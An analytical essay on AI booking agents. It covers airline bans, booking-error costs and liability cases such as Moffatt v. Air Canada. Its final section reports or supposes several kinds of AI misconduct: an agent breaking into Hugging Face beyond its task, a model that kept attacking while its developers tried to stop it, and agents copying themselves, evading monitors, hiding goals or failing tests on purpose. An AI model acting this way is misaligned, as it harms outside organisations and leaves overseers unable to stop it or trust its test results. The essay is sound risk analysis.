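Airlines also have commercial motives for opposing AI agents. On 11 November 2026 United banned outside AI agents from booking its flights, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. United said that sharing passwords with an agent could expose private information and lead to unintended purchases. It also said that an agent can't check a passenger in, because a person has to declare that the bags contain no explosives. But the day before, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, had said he didn't want "another middleman". JetBlue's president, Marty St. George,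 said airlines worried that AI companies would eventually want payment for bookings, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026).

Other airlines have chosen differently. Southwest lets customers search its flights through ChatGPT, and *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights* (Small, 2026) reports that Delta and American have signalled they will allow agents to book in some circumstances. Airlines face much the same security risks, so their different choices suggest that commercial strategy partly explains United's decision.

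The companies that promote agents also have something to sell. Glenn Fogel, the head of Booking.com, wants an assistant that could rebook a disrupted trip, claim the refund and order a car after a single "yes" from the traveller. *Stranded on a Denver tarmac, Booking.com’s CEO envisions the AI* (Lake, 2026) reports that he also warned people about fake listings. These motives matter less if the claims can be checked, and card companies and booking sites could settle much of the argument by publishing error rates.

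### How much a wrong booking costs

Skift imagines an AI agent that is right 80% of the time. A traveller may tolerate that for a $30 trinket but not for a family's $7,000 annual holiday. If every mistake wasted the whole price, the average loss would be $6 on the trinket and $1,400 on the holiday.

A refund may not cover the full loss. *AI Concierge Services*, an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a hypothetical traveller who flies to Rome and finds that the AI agent has booked a hotel in Naples, Florida. If that hotel cost $400 and a last-minute replacement costs three times as much, the traveller pays $800 more than planned, even after a full refund. Further compensation could cover the $800, but money can't make up for missing a wedding or funeral.

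### Who pays for an agent's mistake

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that gave wrong information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

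A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, and that it made the statement carelessly. Moffatt also had to show that relying on the statement was reasonable and led to a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

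Meghan Higgins, a lawyer, notes in Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks* that the ruling applies only to that case, though she expects courts to look to businesses that offer chatbots to consumers when something goes wrong. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, so a company that produced its terms might do better. Moffatt bought the tickets personally, so the ruling doesn't settle who pays when a traveller's own agent makes the purchase.

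In the United States, the traveller probably owes the seller. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the model law that encouraged confirmation screens, also covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person's review. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that under section 14 of the act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. The law firm Proskauer reads the act as holding users responsible by default. If someone asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair for £250, the user may have to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. Developers' terms often disclaim responsibility, though a court may refuse to enforce terms that are grossly unfair.

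Section 10 lets people get out of some mistaken purchases. Future of Privacy Forum thinks it may let a user cancel when nobody had a chance to correct the agent's error, while Proskauer says only that it may be relevant. But section 10 covers an error an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's automated system, so it fits poorly if the traveller gave clear instructions and her own agent got them wrong.

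In *AI가 결제하는 시대* (2026), Korean law professor Park Jeong-in describes a customer who tells an AI agent to book only a fully refundable room for no more than 300,000 won. The agent buys a non-refundable one for 250,000. Park distinguishes whether the customer can cancel with the hotel from whether the agent's operator must pay for the loss. A hotel that displayed its terms correctly has done nothing wrong, so the customer's better claim may be against the operator.

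### Which old remedies still work

The remedies that developed after 1996 mostly assumed that a person would look at the booking.

| Remedy | What happens when an AI agent books |
|---|---|
| Confirmation screen | It fails if only the agent sees it, and works if the agent has to show the traveller |
| Section 10 | It may not apply if the agent made the error, or if the site showed the agent a confirmation screen |
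| 24-hour rule for airline bookings | It still works if somebody notices the mistake in time |
| $50 limit on unauthorised card charges | It still covers theft, but a bank may say the traveller authorised the agent's purchase |
| Booking sites' guarantees | They may still help customers of the site, but the agent's developer may promise nothing |

A confirmation screen works because the traveller knows where she wants to go and may spot an error. Suppose she wants to visit Australia and her AI agent chooses Sydney, Nova Scotia. She might notice that the screen shows a Canadian airport, but the agent compares the screen with its own mistaken plan, finds that they match and pays. A separate program could check the booking against her original request, without the lapses in attention that a person might have. But if it ran on the same model, it might make the same mistake.

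Many companies have therefore brought a person back into the booking process. Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES* reports that ChatGPT's agent hands over to the user for payment. HTS, which supplies booking technology to other companies, says many of its partners want a person's explicit approval before an agent books or pays, according to PhocusWire. Morgan Lewis suggests that for expensive or non-refundable bookings, the traveller should confirm the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms.

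This protection may weaken if agents work well. Proskauer expects that people who get used to an agent could start approving purchases without reading them, and that developers might drop the approval step to save time. Park wants agents to stop automatically when a purchase breaks a condition the customer has called essential, which would work even if nobody were paying attention.

Agents also create a problem that the old remedies never had to address. According to Colhoun, in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*, United now reserves the right to cancel without notice any booking made by an unauthorised agent. A traveller could lose a booking even if the agent got every detail right.

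### The verdict on booking agents

Online booking since 1996 is a close comparison, because the products, companies and typical errors are the same. Most losses then were small enough for refunds and guarantees to cover. The main difference is that travellers used to enter their bookings themselves. Human travel agents are a second useful comparison, since they bought tickets for other people, as AI agents do, and sometimes booked the wrong destination, although customers could phone them.

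Both comparisons suggest that agents will make errors and that few of those errors will be disastrous. Nobody has published an error rate, so it is unclear whether 1% of agents' bookings will contain errors that cost travellers more than $100. That seems unlikely while people approve most purchases, and more likely if they stop.

The research company IDC predicts that AI agents will make 30% of travel bookings by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Travel Agents Pack a Threat for Travel Aggregators*. That would be a much faster change than the move to online booking, since websites sold only about 6% of American airline tickets four years after Travelocity opened. TNMT, a travel research publication, treats travellers' willingness to delegate as one of two main uncertainties. In two of its four scenarios for the 2030s, people still press the payment button themselves.

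The verdict would be most likely to change with a count of errors in several hundred thousand bookings that AI agents made without a person's approval, especially if the same count were available for people who booked for themselves. If the agents made fewer costly errors, the fear would be exaggerated, even though some travellers would still have terrible experiences.

### AI agents that do serious damage beyond their task

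Fears about agents acting beyond their instructions range from a break-in to human extinction, so one date and one size won't cover them all. Here are three checkable events:

- An agent harms an outside organisation in a way its operators never authorised. This happened in 2026.
- By the end of 2028, an agent acting outside its instructions causes at least $1 billion of damage.
- By the end of 2035, an agent goes on doing serious damage for a month after its operators and a government have tried to stop it. This would be loss of control, and if people never regained control it could lead to extinction.

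People often don't notice that they are arguing about different events on this list. One person cites the attack on Hugging Face as proof that loss of control is coming, while another dismisses the risk of billion-dollar damage because no AI has taken over the world.

Tracing the mechanism shows how much of each fear still rests on prediction:

| What has to happen | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|
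| An agent pursues its task in a way nobody authorised | Yes, repeatedly |
| It breaks into an outside organisation's systems | Yes, at Hugging Face and elsewhere |
| It does $1 billion of damage | No |
| It carries on after people notice and try to stop it | Briefly, when Anthropic struggled to turn a model away from an attack |
| It spreads to computers its operators can't reach and keeps running there | No known case |
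| It defeats every later attempt to stop it | No |

People have observed nearly every step in the booking-agent case, but nobody has observed the steps that would make loss of control a catastrophe. Christiano, who compared the Hugging Face attack to an attempted takeover, takes the early steps as strong evidence about the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to the limits people can put on what a system can reach. Informed people therefore differ in how much the same incident changes their view of the risk.

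Motives are less helpful for judging the fear of an AI takeover, because people with and without a financial stake are on both sides. Counting booking errors could make everyone's motives irrelevant, but nobody can count takeovers, so people look harder at who is speaking, even though that doesn't show whether the speaker is right.

#### Losses that nobody can insure

Most people who disagree about the probability of permanent loss of control agree that it would be far worse than a wrong booking. Insurance shows that the two differ in more than size. If 1% of bookings went wrong, at a cost of $500 each, an insurer could cover every traveller for $5 a booking plus its expenses, because the errors would mostly be independent and the premiums of the 99 travellers whose bookings went right would help cover the one whose booking went wrong.

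That arrangement fails if one agent damages thousands of companies on the same day, because the insurer would have to pay nearly all its customers at once. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Refunds and lawsuits correct many booking errors after they happen, but here they would come too late, so protection would have to work in advance.

#### Whether people could still correct the agent

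Corrections work on today's agents, since OpenAI did stop its agents after the attack on Hugging Face. But like a confirmation screen, the off switch protected nobody until a person looked.

As agents multiply, companies will use other AI systems to monitor them. This may work well, since a program can read every message that thousands of agents exchange. But the monitoring system could have the same faults as the agents, as could a booking checker that runs on the same model as the booking agent.

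Informed people disagree most about whether such controls will keep up or an agent will one day defeat them before engineers can learn from the failure. The events of 2026 support both sides a little, because the controls failed several times but people repaired them without a disaster.

#### Comparisons with past software failures

Past software disasters can be used to estimate the chance of billion-dollar damage. NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. If software causes two such disasters a decade, the chance of another within two years is about one in three. NotPetya was a deliberate attack and the CrowdStrike update was an accident. Neither was caused by an AI agent acting outside its instructions, so a disaster of that kind should be less likely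 than one in three. But agents that can break into systems may make billion-dollar software disasters more common.

The nearest precedent for software that people can't get rid of is probably Conficker, a self-copying program that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and reached millions of them. Security companies cut many copies off from the criminals who controlled them, yet hundreds of thousands of computers still carried it in 2015. It did much less damage than experts had feared. Conficker shows that people can fail to remove a program without facing a catastrophe, but it could not plan or invent a new way to spread when somebody blocked the old one.

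For permanent loss of control, sceptics and worriers start from different reference classes, and the procedure can't choose between them.

#### Evidence that would change people's minds

A single event could settle the claim about billion-dollar damage. If none occurs by the end of 2028, even though companies have given far more capable agents wide access to their systems, people should lower their estimates for later years. They should lower them much less if none occurs because companies restricted the agents' access.

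It is harder to find evidence about loss of control that both sides would accept. An agent that people noticed and still couldn't stop for a month would persuade many sceptics, but by then the harm would have begun. A safer test is to ask an agent, inside a sealed network, to copy itself and avoid being switched off. Success would show that the agent could do this, but not that it would do so without being asked. Even such a finding would have left the median sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thinking a catastrophe very unlikely.

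If an agent failed the test, sceptics would be more reassured than worriers, who suspect that a capable agent might fail on purpose. That suspicion is reasonable, but it could be used to dismiss any reassuring result. Worriers can avoid this by naming a result that would lower their estimate. For example, researchers could secretly train some models to hide a goal, then ask a separate team to identify them. If the team could do so reliably, and then found no hidden goals in the most capable agents, a good test record should count for more.
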